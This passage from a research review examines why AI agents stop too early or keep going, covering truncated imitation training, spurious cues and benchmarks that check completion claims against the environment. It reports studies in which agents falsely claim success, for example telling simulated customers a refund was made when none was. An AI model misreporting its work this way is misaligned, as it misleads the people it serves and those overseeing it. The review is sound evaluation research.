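Success rose up to 12K and then levelled off. Individual tasks still changed between 12K and 16K, with 11 tasks gaining a total of 18 successes and 13 tasks losing a total of 19. On two other benchmarks, the number of successes also rose up to 12K and then stayed about the same.

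The cut removes many of the teacher's stop actions. In a later experiment, Dang and colleagues selected from the trajectories that run past 8K, and the sizes of their selections imply a pool of about 39,000. The 8K model therefore never saw how roughly two thirds of the tasks ended, and the 4K model saw no more endings than the 8K model did. All the remaining stop actions came from shorter trajectories.

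Some of the remaining stop actions may be wrong. Pi and colleagues took many of their tasks from existing collections of mathematics and coding problems and had no tests for them. Dang and colleagues kept only completed trajectories, but for tasks without tests, "completed" presumably means only that the teacher marked the task as finished. When Pi and colleagues ran the same teacher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks with tests, it solved 52.4% of them.

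### Early stopping is inferred from success counts

Dang and colleagues conclude that the 4K model stops too soon, the 12K model runs for about the right length of time and the 16K model runs too long. They infer early stopping rather than measuring it directly. Their appendix on behaviour gives success counts, run lengths and descriptions of runs they read by hand, but doesn't count how often a model issued a stop action before completing the task.

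The researchers' main evidence for persistence is that successes after an error rose from 61 to 83, as counted by a program that searched the terminal output for error messages. But successes without an error rose too, and recoveries fell slightly as a share of all successes, from 78% at 4K to 75% at 16K. A model that had become better at every part of the work could produce the same numbers. When the researchers classified successes on 36 tasks by hand, the share of recoveries rose from 39% to 44%. They caution that this share alone isn't evidence of persistence, since some tasks are almost impossible to solve without an error.

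Comparing the models on the same task is more informative. In one task, the agent has to modernise a build script for Fortran code, and the build must fail before the agent can repair it. The 4K model succeeded in two of eight attempts, the 8K and 12K models in three each, and the 16K model in seven.

On another task, writing a simple web scraper, the 4K model never recovered after seeing the bug. In some runs it dismissed the faulty output as acceptable, which is consistent with early stopping. In others it used up its remaining steps on an unrelated error. Training on short beginnings therefore did not always make the agent stop early. On a task with the text editor Vim, the 4K model averaged 28.3 turns per run, compared with 13.0 for the 8K model.

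Dang and colleagues come closest to counting false claims of completion for two models from the later experiment. One completed 209 runs and had 126 successful attempts, and the other completed 197 and had 114. If "completed" means the agent declared the task finished, each model made about 83 false claims. The paper doesn't define the word, and it gives no such figures for the four models in the table.

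The evidence for over-persistence at 16K is also mixed. Successful runs averaged 12.7 turns, up from 10.8 at 12K, but part of this increase may reflect success on tasks that need long runs. On the web scraper task, the 16K model showed both over-persistence and premature termination. It often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem, and then either kept correcting it or broke the script. In other runs, it checked only a few general properties and stopped with defects remaining.

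### Discarding long attempts and cutting them short

The two experiments treat long tasks differently.

| | Shen and colleagues | Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attempts | The agent itself | A stronger teacher |
| Attempts longer than the limit | Discarded | Cut, with the beginning kept |
| Stop actions seen with the shortest limit | Only from tasks done within 5 steps | Only from trajectories that end within 4K tokens |
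| Evidence that the long tasks continue | None | The steps before the cut |
| Other differences from longer limits | Fewer successes, easier tasks, less text | Less text, fewer endings |
| Evidence of early stopping | Observed in tests, without a rate | Inferred |

In the worked example in the theory section, discarding long tasks made step count a perfect stop cue, while cutting them short did not. The experimental results fit this, since the clearest report of early stopping comes from the agent trained without any long attempts. But the experiments also differ in base model, kind of task and training method, and they don't measure early stopping in the same way. A direct test would start from one set of trajectories and compare discarding the long ones with cutting them short.

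The 4K model may also have stopped early because it had seen few late repairs, and an agent that doesn't know how to fix a fault may accept the faulty result and stop. *KLong* (2026) describes a way to keep the late stages of trajectories that are too long for a model's context window, by splitting them into overlapping pieces and repeating the essential early context in each.

### The trade-off in the bias-complexity bound

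Dang and colleagues offer a theoretical account of why longer supervision stops helping. Suppose the full task has $T$ decisions and the student trains on the first $H$ of them, from $N$ teacher trajectories. Let $\hat\pi_H$ be the policy that best fits this data, and $\pi_T^\star$ the best available policy for the full task. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_T(\hat\pi_H) \le L_T(\pi_T^\star) + B(H) + E(H), \quad\text{where}\quad E(H) = \Gamma M\left(\frac{2\log(2/\delta) + 2\,\mathcal{C}(H)}{N}\right)^{1/2}.$$

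Here $L_T$ is the imitation loss over the whole task, so $B(H)$ and $E(H)$ together limit the student's extra loss. Many policies may fit the first $H$ decisions equally well and then behave differently. $B(H)$, the bias from cutting, is the extra loss of the worst of them. For example, if a teacher's task takes 15 steps and the student sees the first 10, a policy that copies those 10 steps and then stops fits the data as well as one that finishes the task. $B(10)$ is therefore at least as large as the extra loss of the policy that stops. When $H = T$, the student sees the whole task and $B(T)$ is zero.

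$E(H)$ is the estimation error. $\mathcal{C}(H)$ is the logarithm of the number of policies that behave differently somewhere within the first $H$ decisions, and it never decreases as $H$ grows. $M$ is the largest possible loss on one decision, and $\Gamma$ limits how much an error on the first $H$ decisions can grow over the whole task. Four times as many trajectories would halve $E(H)$, so more data makes longer supervision more worthwhile.

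The bound is consistent with the observed plateau but doesn't establish its cause. It limits the loss on histories the teacher visited, whereas a deployed agent produces its own histories. Dang and colleagues also assume that $B(H)$ does not increase with $H$. They state that the bound implies nothing about task success or persistence, so over-persistence at 16K is an empirical observation.

### Selective refinement

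Given this trade-off, Dang and colleagues tried introducing the late stages more gradually. Starting with the 8K model, they ranked the trajectories that continue past 8K tokens by the probability the model assigned to the teacher's next few thousand tokens. They then trained the model further on the highest-ranked 25%, 50% or 75%, up to 12K or 16K tokens.

The best result was 126 successful attempts, from using the top-ranked 75% of eligible trajectories in the second stage at 16K. Ordinary 16K training gave 110. The top 50% gave 122 and took 23% less total training time than ordinary training. But most of the improvement seems to come from training in two stages. When Dang and colleagues used every eligible trajectory in the second stage, without ranking, the model reached 123. A random 75% gave 122, and the lowest-ranked 75% gave 114. The ranking mattered more at 12K, where the top 25%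 gave 125 successes and a random 25% gave 116.

Ordinary training also made only two passes through its data, while two-stage training made two in each stage. A fairer comparison would train the ordinary models for as long as the two-stage models.

The second stage also offers some evidence about whether the model uses length as a cue to stop. This stage left out every trajectory that ends within 8K tokens, so the model trained further only on long tasks. On two tasks, its attempts became much shorter than with ordinary 16K training. With the top 50%, runs on a task to write a small server for Fibonacci numbers fell from 14.0 turns to 7.9, and runs on a package repair task fell from 17.5 to 9.9. The model may simply have become better at these tasks, but if it chose when to stop only by imitating the lengths in its data, its attempts should have become longer. Refinement didn't help on every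 task, since successes on the Vim task fell from three in eight to none.

### Interaction limits in reinforcement learning

Other researchers have varied the interaction limit while training agents by reinforcement learning. Filtered behaviour cloning discards attempts that run out of steps, but many reinforcement learning methods penalise them, so a short limit can directly discourage long attempts.

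Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, start training with a low limit on the number of turns and raise it in stages. They found that allowing many turns from the start led to redundant actions and could make training collapse. In their account, the agent learns basic skills under the low limit, and the higher limits then help it explore and avoid shortcuts. *TCOD* (2026) applies a similar schedule to on-policy distillation, gradually increasing the number of steps the student takes.

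In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained agents with fixed limits of 10 to 80 turns. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, a 7-billion-parameter model scored about 17% with a limit of 10 and about 60% with a limit of 30, counting the best of eight attempts. Raising the limit above 30 did not systematically improve scores. On BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, scores levelled off at a limit of about 20.

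They then let the agent's own successes set the limit. If $P_{90}$ is the length within which 90% of recent successes finish, the limit changes from $K_t$ to

$$K_{t+1} = 0.9\,K_t + 0.1\,(P_{90}+10),$$

within fixed bounds. Suppose the limit is 50 and 90% of successes finish within 20 turns. The next limit is then 48, and if the successes stay that short, it gradually approaches 30. The extra 10 turns leave the agent room to attempt longer tasks than it has yet solved.

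With the 7-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 39.5% on AppWorld and 71.6% on BFCL. A fast-growing schedule like that of Shen and colleagues averaged 37.3% and 55.8%, and a fixed limit of 15 averaged 21.5% and 66.9%. A growing limit can therefore do worse than a short fixed one, as it did on BFCL. Zhang and colleagues compare success rates, so the low AppWorld score with the limit of 15 could reflect early stopping or weaker skills.

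The step limit at test time also affects how agents compare. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning lose much of their advantage over the base model when the test allows only a few turns, and on some tasks they do worse. Shen and colleagues tested every agent with a limit of 30 steps, which reveals early stopping in an agent trained with a limit of 5, whereas a 5-step test could have hidden it.

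Over-persistence also occurs in agents outside these training experiments. *SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control devices, measures success after ten turns in two ways. The first counts only goals achieved in attempts the agent had already ended, while the second cuts off every attempt at that point and counts all goals achieved. For five leading models, the second measure was 19.0 to 44.8 percentage points higher, because the agents had often achieved the goal but kept going. The benchmark tests finished models and doesn't vary their training, so this behavior can't be traced to long demonstrations.

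### Which cue did the agents learn?

Shen and colleagues and Dang and colleagues controlled how much of each task their agents saw in training, so their results are stronger evidence about causes than observations of agents that have already been trained. Within each experiment, the agents started as the same model and trained with the same method, so any differences beyond chance come from the limit on how much they saw or from something that changed with it. The web experiment makes it likely that training only on short successful attempts can lead an agent to stop early, but it doesn't separate the effect of short attempts from the effects of less data and easier tasks.

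Even a perfectly controlled length effect would have several possible explanations. The web agent might have counted its steps, or stopped at pages that look like the end of an easy task, or stopped at a phrase in its reasoning that usually came just before an answer. It might also have become more inclined to stop everywhere, regardless of cues. Removing long attempts from the data makes all of these behaviors more likely.

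To tell which feature an agent relies on when it stops, a researcher would have to change one feature while leaving the others alone. If the task is to change a delivery address, for instance, the researcher could add two harmless clicks at the start. An agent that counts steps would then stop two steps earlier in the original task, while an agent that relies on the page would stop at the same point as before. To test whether an agent relies on the page, the researcher could show the desired address before the agent has changed anything. Neither group ran tests of this kind.

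## Experiments that separate the surface cue from the task

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested whether agents rely on the names of their actions by changing only those names. Trajectory-SFT is behaviour cloning on a stronger model's trajectories. A model trained this way may learn what an action does, or only which string usually comes next. If the test uses the same names as the training data, both kinds of agent can get the same score.

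### Renaming the actions

Gu and colleagues put a translation layer between the agent and its environment. The layer replaces the action names in everything the agent reads and translates the agent's commands back before the environment runs them. The tasks and the effects of the actions stay the same, and the prompt still describes what each action does. One version uses synonyms, so "click" becomes "press", and the other uses meaningless labels such as z1 and z2. An agent that writes an old name gets an error message.

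The tests cover 16 environments from two benchmark collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. For AgentGym, the researchers fine-tuned two sizes each of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on its own trajectories and tested every model before and after. The table shows some of the scores out of 100, with the two kinds of renaming averaged. ALFWorld simulates household chores, SciWorld science experiments, and WebShop an online shop.

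| | Before training, original names | Before training, new names | After training, original names | After training, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma 3 12B | 22.5 | 26.0 | 46.0 | 22.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 |
| SciWorld, Gemma 3 12B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 84.7 | 53.8 |
| SciWorld, Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 53.0 | 86.2 | 63.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 13.9 | 86.4 | 82.6 |

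On ALFWorld, training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 5 points under the original action names and lowered it by 12.5 under the new ones. On SciWorld, the trained models still outscored the untrained ones after the renaming, but by much less. On WebShop, Qwen3-8B kept almost all of its improvement. The models had therefore learned something about the tasks as well as the names, and the balance varied by environment. Gu and colleagues suggest that agents memorize the names when they have to master many actions from few examples; SciWorld has 26 actions, while WebShop has two.

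The trained agents often kept using the old names after the environment rejected them. On SciWorld with synonyms, the trained Gemma 3 4B wrote an old name about 13 times per task, while the untrained model did so about once every seven tasks.

The researchers also tested older agents that other groups had trained on AgentBench trajectories. The middle-sized AgentLM model fell from 61.2 on AgentBench's version of WebShop to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless names, while GPT-3.5's score rose under both. This comparison is weaker because AgentLM builds on Llama 2, and the researchers give no scores for Llama 2. GPT-5 mini also fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with meaningless names, so a large drop need not come from this kind of training.

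### Measuring a preference for familiar names

A drop in score shows that an agent fails without the familiar names, but not how strongly it prefers them. Gu and colleagues therefore gave agents both names for every action at once. If an agent uses the original names $n_{\text{ori}}^{(k)}$ times in task $k$ and the synonyms $n_{\text{syn}}^{(k)}$ times, its Interface Reliance over $K$ tasks is

$$\mathrm{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{ori}}^{(k)}+1}{n_{\text{syn}}^{(k)}+1}\right).$$

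A value of 1 means no preference. An agent that used the original name seven times and the synonym once in every task would score 8/2, or 4. The logarithm keeps a few long tasks from dominating the average. The researchers ran every test twice, switching which set of names was listed first.

On SciWorld, training raised this measure from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma 3 4B. But on AgentBench's WebShop, the AgentLM models scored about 1 despite their collapse under renaming, possibly because an agent that always picks whichever name comes first also scores about 1 when the two orders are averaged.

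This study scores only success at the task, so it does not measure stopping, even though some of the renamed actions end an attempt, such as "finish", which becomes "done" or "submit". Gu and colleagues print one database run in which the agent gave the column heading "Total" as its final answer without running a query. This looks like a premature answer, but it is a single example. The renaming also changes what the agent must write, whereas a stop cue is something the agent reads.

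### Cues planted in reinforcement learning

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, changed what the agent reads and trained it by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search the web or run Python code. The training set held 500 factual questions, where search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where Python is useful. In one run, they put a label resembling a web-index entry in front of every factual question. The label has no bearing on whether a question needs a search.

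They then tested the agent on mathematics problems with and without the label. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the agent's search rate was 40.1% with the label and 0.9% without it. This is a difference of 39.2 percentage points, though the paper's abstract calls it an increase of up to 39%. On harder problems, the difference was 19.9 points. The label made almost no difference before training, and it raised the search rate of an agent trained without the label by at most 1.4 points.

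Accuracy on GSM8K was only slightly lower with the label (83.0%) than without it (84.4%), despite the unneeded searches, so a test that scored only answers would have missed the shortcut. The training reward could not detect it either, since it depended only on the final answer. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers added a penalty for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary.

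In the reverse experiment, by contrast, putting labels that suggested code on the mathematics problems did not make the agent run noticeably more Python on factual questions than an agent trained without the labels. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can learn to associate a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool reliably. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on the mathematics problems.

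A related meaning also helped. When the code labels appeared on the factual questions instead, they raised searches on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 points, although the agent had learned to search well. The evidence on competence is weaker, because it compares one tool the agent learned with one it didn't, and the two differ in other ways. No run tested an agent that had learned Python well. Each condition had a single training run of 30 steps.

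To test how reliable a cue must be, the researchers used a different one, an instruction to put the answer between tags, and varied the share of cued training questions that called for search. At 80%, the cue still raised searches on the harder mathematics by 11.7 points, but at 70% it had no effect. They leave open whether other cues have a similar threshold.

This experiment shows that shortcuts also arise outside imitation learning, though it does not measure stopping either. In the main runs, search helped on every cued training question, so following the cue never reduced the agent's reward. Cloning has the same problem when a stop cue accompanies every success. But a false stop fails the task and loses the reward, while an unneeded search is often harmless.

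### Networks trained with and without an end marker

An older experiment by Newman and colleagues does concern endings. Using strings of brackets, they had found that training networks to predict an end-of-sequence marker made them track position. They ran the same comparison, with and without the marker, on two other tasks, including one in which wrong stops can be observed directly.

That task is SCAN, in which a network turns an instruction into a list of actions. For example, "turn left twice" becomes two left turns. The instruction determines when the output should end. Newman and colleagues trained networks on outputs up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones, up to 48 actions. They tested the networks trained with the marker in two ways, first letting them end their own output, then blocking the marker and cutting the output at the correct length. The second test is a form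 of oracle stopping because it removes errors about when to stop. The table gives the median percentage of entirely correct outputs across five training runs.

| Longest output in training | 22 | 26 | 32 | 36 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, ends its own output | 16 | 61 | 67 | 47 | 85 |
| Same network, stopped at the correct length | 18 | 71 | 84 | 81 | 95 |
| Recurrent network trained without the marker, stopped at the correct length | 61 | 83 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
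| Transformer, ends its own output | 0 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Same transformer, stopped at the correct length | 53 | 76 | 66 | 100 | 97 |
| Transformer trained without the marker, stopped at the correct length | 58 | 82 | 82 | 100 | 100 |

The transformer was trained on outputs that all ended correctly and were at most 36 actions long. On longer outputs, it got every one wrong when it chose where to end and every one right when the researchers stopped it. It had therefore learned which actions to produce, but not when to end.

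The recurrent network trained on outputs of up to 22 actions also produced the wrong actions, so stopping it at the correct length hardly helped. Once the end marker became its most likely output, its internal state stayed in one small region. If the researchers made it continue, it tended to repeat its last action or add irrelevant ones. Both kinds of network tracked position to some extent in this task, which requires counting.

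For the last task, German-to-English translation, Newman and colleagues removed the final punctuation from the training sentences because the network could use a full stop to predict that the end was near. They suspect that the marker had a less consistent effect in this task because ordinary sentences contain subtler signs of length that both groups of networks could use.

### Length in the internal states of language models

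These were small networks trained from scratch in 2020. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, looked for something similar in instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted a linear function that predicted from the models' internal states how many tokens of a response remained. Before the response began, the function predicted its total length better than a constant guess did. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the average error was 42 tokens, against 59 for the best constant.

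The estimate also changed as a response went on. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, it rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait" but barely changed at other comparable positions. That average comes from only 55 occurrences, and the function may have learned only to react to that word. In Llama, shifting the internal states along the direction the function had learned changed the average response length from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283.

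Merzouk and colleagues point out that none of this shows that the model uses the estimate to determine when to stop. They didn't compare the effect with pushing along random directions or check whether the shortened responses still reached the right answer. The estimate could also be useful, since a model might base it on the work still to do. It would be a shortcut only if it came from how long such responses usually are, and the linear function can't distinguish these two sources. The experiments also use single responses rather than an agent's multi-step attempts.

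### Moving the stops in a coding agent's training data

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, changed where the stops occur in an agent's training data to reduce over-persistence. When Qwen3.6-27B repairs software in mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program, its own tests pass in 60% of its attempts. It then runs about 18 more commands, but in at least 80% of those attempts it submits the code it already had when the tests passed.

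The researchers took the agent's own attempts and inserted a stop where its tests had passed twice on the same version of the code. They fine-tuned the agent on 215 of these stops and 896 examples of continuing at earlier points. Averaged over six training runs, the cost on 256 new tasks fell by 30% and the share of tasks solved fell by 1.2 percentage points. The change in the share solved ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.2 across the runs.

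A comparison agent trained with stops at random earlier commands gave up and solved only 2.2% of its tasks. Another was trained with stops at the times when the rule would have ended a different attempt, rather than after a passing test, and its solve rate was 14.6 points lower. Fine-tuning on the same attempts without inserted stops saved nothing. These comparisons used an earlier scoring method that missed some code changes, but the effect of the random stops is too large to depend on such details.

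This is direct evidence that cloning badly placed stops makes an agent stop too early. Giving the stops realistic timing didn't prevent early stopping. But when the stops followed visible evidence, a few hundred examples were enough for the agent to learn the rule. That agent's decisions differed from the rule in at most 2.2% of cases on the original agent's recorded attempts.

The rule is imperfect because the benchmark's hidden tests, which define success, failed in about 30% of the attempts where the agent's own tests passed. Yang, Xue and colleagues also tried basing the stops on the hidden tests, but the agent couldn't learn these stops from what it could see, as the argument about an expert's hidden knowledge would predict.

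The trained agent may be responding to the test results, or it may have learned to stop after running the same command twice. The researchers could have checked which by showing it two passing runs of an irrelevant test while a known bug remained.

### What a direct test of stop cues would need

A direct test would train an agent by imitation, then move or remove a completion cue and record when the agent stops. No one seems to have published such a test on a language model agent. *ResCue* (2026) uses part of this method in robot control. It trains a robot policy by imitation with an extra image that marks the target object, then changes only that image. Success fell from 56.5% to 46.9% without the mark and to 24.6% when the mark was on the wrong object. A misleading cue can therefore do more harm than a missing one, so a test of stopping should include both.

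Suppose the banner "Your changes have been saved" appears just before the expert stops in every demonstration of the address task. The experimenter can separate the banner from the success criterion by preparing four versions of the final page.

| | Page marks the new address for delivery | Page marks the old address for delivery |
|---|---|---|
| **Banner shown** | The agent should stop, as in the demonstrations | The agent should continue, but one that relies on the banner stops |
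| **No banner** | The agent should stop, but one that relies on the banner continues | The agent should continue |

In the top right cell, the banner could refer to a new phone number the agent has just saved. The page must clearly show that the old address is still in use. Otherwise, an agent that stops at the banner could be making a sensible inference from incomplete information, and its stopping would not be evidence of a shortcut.

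Let $s(b,m)$ be the share of histories at which the agent stops, where $b$ is 1 if the banner appears and $m$ is 1 if the page marks the new address. The banner's effect on false stops is $s(1,0)-s(0,0)$. Suppose this is 80% − 5% = 75 percentage points after cloning and 30% − 5% = 25 points for the same model before cloning. Cloning then increased the banner's effect by 50 points. The comparison is necessary because models also stop early without cloning, as Shen and colleagues found with an address book.

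Those 50 points could still come from fine-tuning in general. To test this, the experimenter could train a second clone on the same demonstrations but with the banner on randomly chosen pages. If only the first clone stops at the banner, the cause is the link between the banner and stopping in its training data. The experimenter could weaken this link in steps, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues did with their cue, to see how many exceptions the agent needs before it ignores the banner. Adding the four versions of the page to the training data would be a test and possibly a remedy.

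An agent might also stop because it can't produce the right next action. To check this, the experimenter could block the stop action in the top right cell and let the agent continue. If it then changes the address, it was able to finish the task when it stopped.

Starting with fixed histories would be best, because every agent then faces the same decision. Such comparisons also need far fewer tasks. Yang, Xue and colleagues calculate that they could detect a change of 2 percentage points with 56 tasks by applying a stopping rule to recorded attempts, but would need 1,184 tasks with separate attempts. Complete attempts would still be necessary afterwards, because an agent that relies on the banner may rarely meet it at the wrong time.

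*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) already pairs starting points where the work is incomplete with ones where the agent can properly stop. It counts both premature stops and needless continuation, so an agent that never stops can't get a perfect score. But it compares ways of controlling one agent rather than ways of training it, and it doesn't vary whether a misleading cue is present, only whether the work is complete.

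The same design would work for other possible cues besides the banner, such as a closing phrase in the agent's notes, the number of steps taken, or the agent's own last action, which some driving policies learn to copy. Repeating the experiment with an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks and banners would show whether imitation makes this shortcut more likely.

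## Benchmarks that check an agent's completion claim against the state of the environment

Several benchmarks count how often agents claim to have finished when they haven't. This requires recording the agent's claim separately from the state of the environment, because a single success rate doesn't show whether the agent claimed to have finished the tasks it failed.

Suppose three agents each try 100 times to change a delivery address.

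| | Address changed, agent stopped and reported it | Address changed, agent kept going until the limit | Address unchanged, agent claimed success | Address unchanged, agent kept going until the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Agent B | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Agent C | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

All three agents score 40% on a benchmark that requires the agent to change the address and then stop. Agent C scores 80% and the other two score 40% on a benchmark that checks only the shop's records. Neither benchmark distinguishes Agent A, which makes 60 false success claims, from Agent B, which makes none.

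The rate of false claims also depends on the denominator. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots, uses three rates: the share of attempts that the agent declares complete (100% for Agent A), the share of those declarations that are false (60%), and the share of failed attempts that end in a declaration of success (100%). The benchmarks below mostly report the third rate. They check claims against the environment, whereas *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) checks them against the agent's own tool records.

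### VIGIL: reaching the goal and reporting it

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark in which agents act in simulated houses. At each step, the agent sees one image from its own viewpoint and can move, look up or down, or interact with an object by choosing a point in the image. It learns whether an action worked only from the images that follow. To end an attempt, it must submit a report with a status such as "success", "fail" or "open". The benchmark has 1,000 episodes in eight families of 125, with limits of 5 to 40 steps.

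Chen and colleagues score each attempt $\tau$ twice. $W(\tau)$ is 1 if the goal condition holds when the attempt ends and 0 if not. The other score also requires a correct report:

$$B(\tau) = W(\tau)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the last action is a report that matches the final state}].$$

An agent that turns on the right lamp and then wanders until its steps run out gets $W=1$ and $B=0$. An agent that never finds the lamp gets 0 on both, whatever it reports. $W$ and $B$ become percentages when averaged over all episodes.

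Chen and colleagues tested 20 models and examined ten of them in more detail. The table shows five of the ten.

| | W | B | Episodes with the goal reached but no report | False reports of success | Share of these at zero progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 4 | 225 | 80% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 17 | 353 | 88% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 201 | 49 | 84% |
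| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4 | 302 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 15 | 650 | 88% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, but their scores on $B$ differ by 19.7 percentage points. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes but never submitted a report in 201 of them. In those episodes, it mostly kept moving around the house after reaching the goal (over-persistence).

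Doubao usually reported success when it reached the goal, but it also made about seven times as many false reports of success as InternVL. False reports don't lower its score on $B$, because an attempt that misses the goal already counts as 0. The difference between $W$ and $B$ therefore measures only what goes wrong after the agent has reached the goal. Claude Sonnet 4 has a difference of just 4.1 points, although it falsely reported success in 650 of 1,000 episodes. Chen and colleagues warn against reading a small difference as a sign of reliable reporting.

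They also recalculated $B$ as if every attempt had ended with a report of "success". InternVL's score would have risen to 29.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4's would have fallen to 16.0%. They take the drop as confirmation that Claude Sonnet 4's reports don't match the state of the world. But the whole drop comes from one family of tasks, in which the agent must say whether an object is open or closed, or on or off, so "success" is never the right answer. On the other seven families, claiming success every time can't lower an agent's score, because $B$ gives no credit for admitting failure. Studies of premature termination that use VIGIL therefore need to examine false reports as well as $B$.

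The open-or-closed tasks show errors of judgement most clearly because the agent doesn't have to change anything. In one episode, a closed microwave is in view from the start, and from the same first image Gemini 3.1 Pro reported "closed" and Doubao reported "open". But a wrong report doesn't always reflect a wrong judgement. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model tuned for robotics, had the object in view at the end of 94.4% of the open-or-closed episodes but scored 0 on $B$ because it only ever reported "success" or "fail".

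### False reports at zero progress

Across the ten models, between 65% and 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made exactly zero task progress. The evaluator computes progress from each task's conditions, such as the distance to the target and the state of the object, so zero progress means the agent got no closer to the target and changed nothing that matters to the task.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for false completion claims. The model may misjudge the state of the environment and believe it has finished, or it may claim completion as a default way to end an attempt, whatever it has seen. The benchmark records only behaviour, so it can't distinguish between the two.

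An agent with zero progress may still have made a reasonable attempt. In the simplest family, the agent has five steps to click on a named object that is already in view. If it clicks on the wrong object and reports success, its progress is presumably zero. False reports at more than 75% progress were rare or absent in all ten models. This doesn't fit the simplest account of stop cues, in which an agent does most of the work and stops one step too soon at a familiar sign. A cue that appears early could still be responsible. For instance, an agent might stop because the target is in view.

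The standard prompt tells agents not to claim completion just because a scene looks plausible. Removing the two sentences with this warning had little effect on the overall results when Chen and colleagues retested 20 open-weight configurations, with $B$ changing by at most 4.8 points in any of them.

### Telling agents whether their actions worked

An agent can wrongly report success because it didn't detect that an action failed, such as trying to open a fridge from too far away. Chen and colleagues tested how many false reports come from such failures. After every action, they told the agent whether the object had been out of reach and whether something had blocked its path, but not whether it had reached the goal.

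Four of the ten models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao, gained 8 to 14 points on $W$ and 12 to 13 points on $B$. These models already reported most of the goals they reached, so reaching more goals raised both scores. The other six gained at most 4.5 points on $W$ and 3 points on $B$.

With the feedback, Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, from about 70%, and its average attempt grew from 6.8 steps to 10.8. But $B$ rose by only 0.9 points, and more attempts ended without any report. The feedback made the agent stop later without making it much better at the tasks. Some of its false reports therefore seem to have resulted from missing information about failed actions. InternVL carried on without a report almost as often as before, which supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that failed actions alone don't explain these errors.

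VIGIL uses simulated houses and requires the agent to give a report at the end of every attempt. Chen and colleagues note that this requirement may produce errors that would not appear if the agent only had to stop.

### False success in customer service

In the workshop paper *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looks for false success claims in agent attempts that other researchers had recorded. Most of the attempts come from tau2-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. The agent might tell the customer that a refund is on its way when the database shows none. The benchmark compares the final state of the environment with the correct one, so it catches the failure but doesn't record what the agent claimed.

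Advani collected 9,876 of these attempts by eight models and sorted the 1,730 failures by the wording of the agent's last message. A program looked for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and phrases that admit failure or transfer the customer to a person. A failure counts as a false success if the message contains only the first kind of phrase, and as an honest failure if it contains only the second. The rest are ambiguous. The phrase "has been" is a loose criterion, but when Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand, 91.5% were right.

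| | Failed attempts | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These percentages are shares of failures; false successes make up about 6% of all 9,876 attempts. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but in its false successes the reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

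In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the device's state independently, while in the other two domains only the agent can access the records. A customer who sees that the phone still has no signal can contradict the agent before the conversation ends. This would explain the low rate in telecom, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because telecom is the only domain of this kind and differs from the other two in further ways.

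The labels show that the agent made a false claim, but not whether it could still have completed the task, so a false claim in these conversations isn't necessarily premature termination.

### How the AppWorld figure arises

Advani's other set of attempts comes from AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. The agent ends each attempt by writing a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, so no one has to interpret its wording. The benchmark then tests whether the apps are in the right state.

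Of the 1,879 failures that Advani analysed, 1,425 (75.8%) carried the status "success" and 454 carried "fail". The percentage depends heavily on which attempts the analysis includes. The public records contain 8,190 attempts by four older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, in combination with four agent designs. Two of the designs wrote "success" every time they wrote a status, 2,602 times in total. Their status therefore carries no information about whether the agent thought it had succeeded, so Advani left both designs out. The analysis also excludes attempts that ended without a status.

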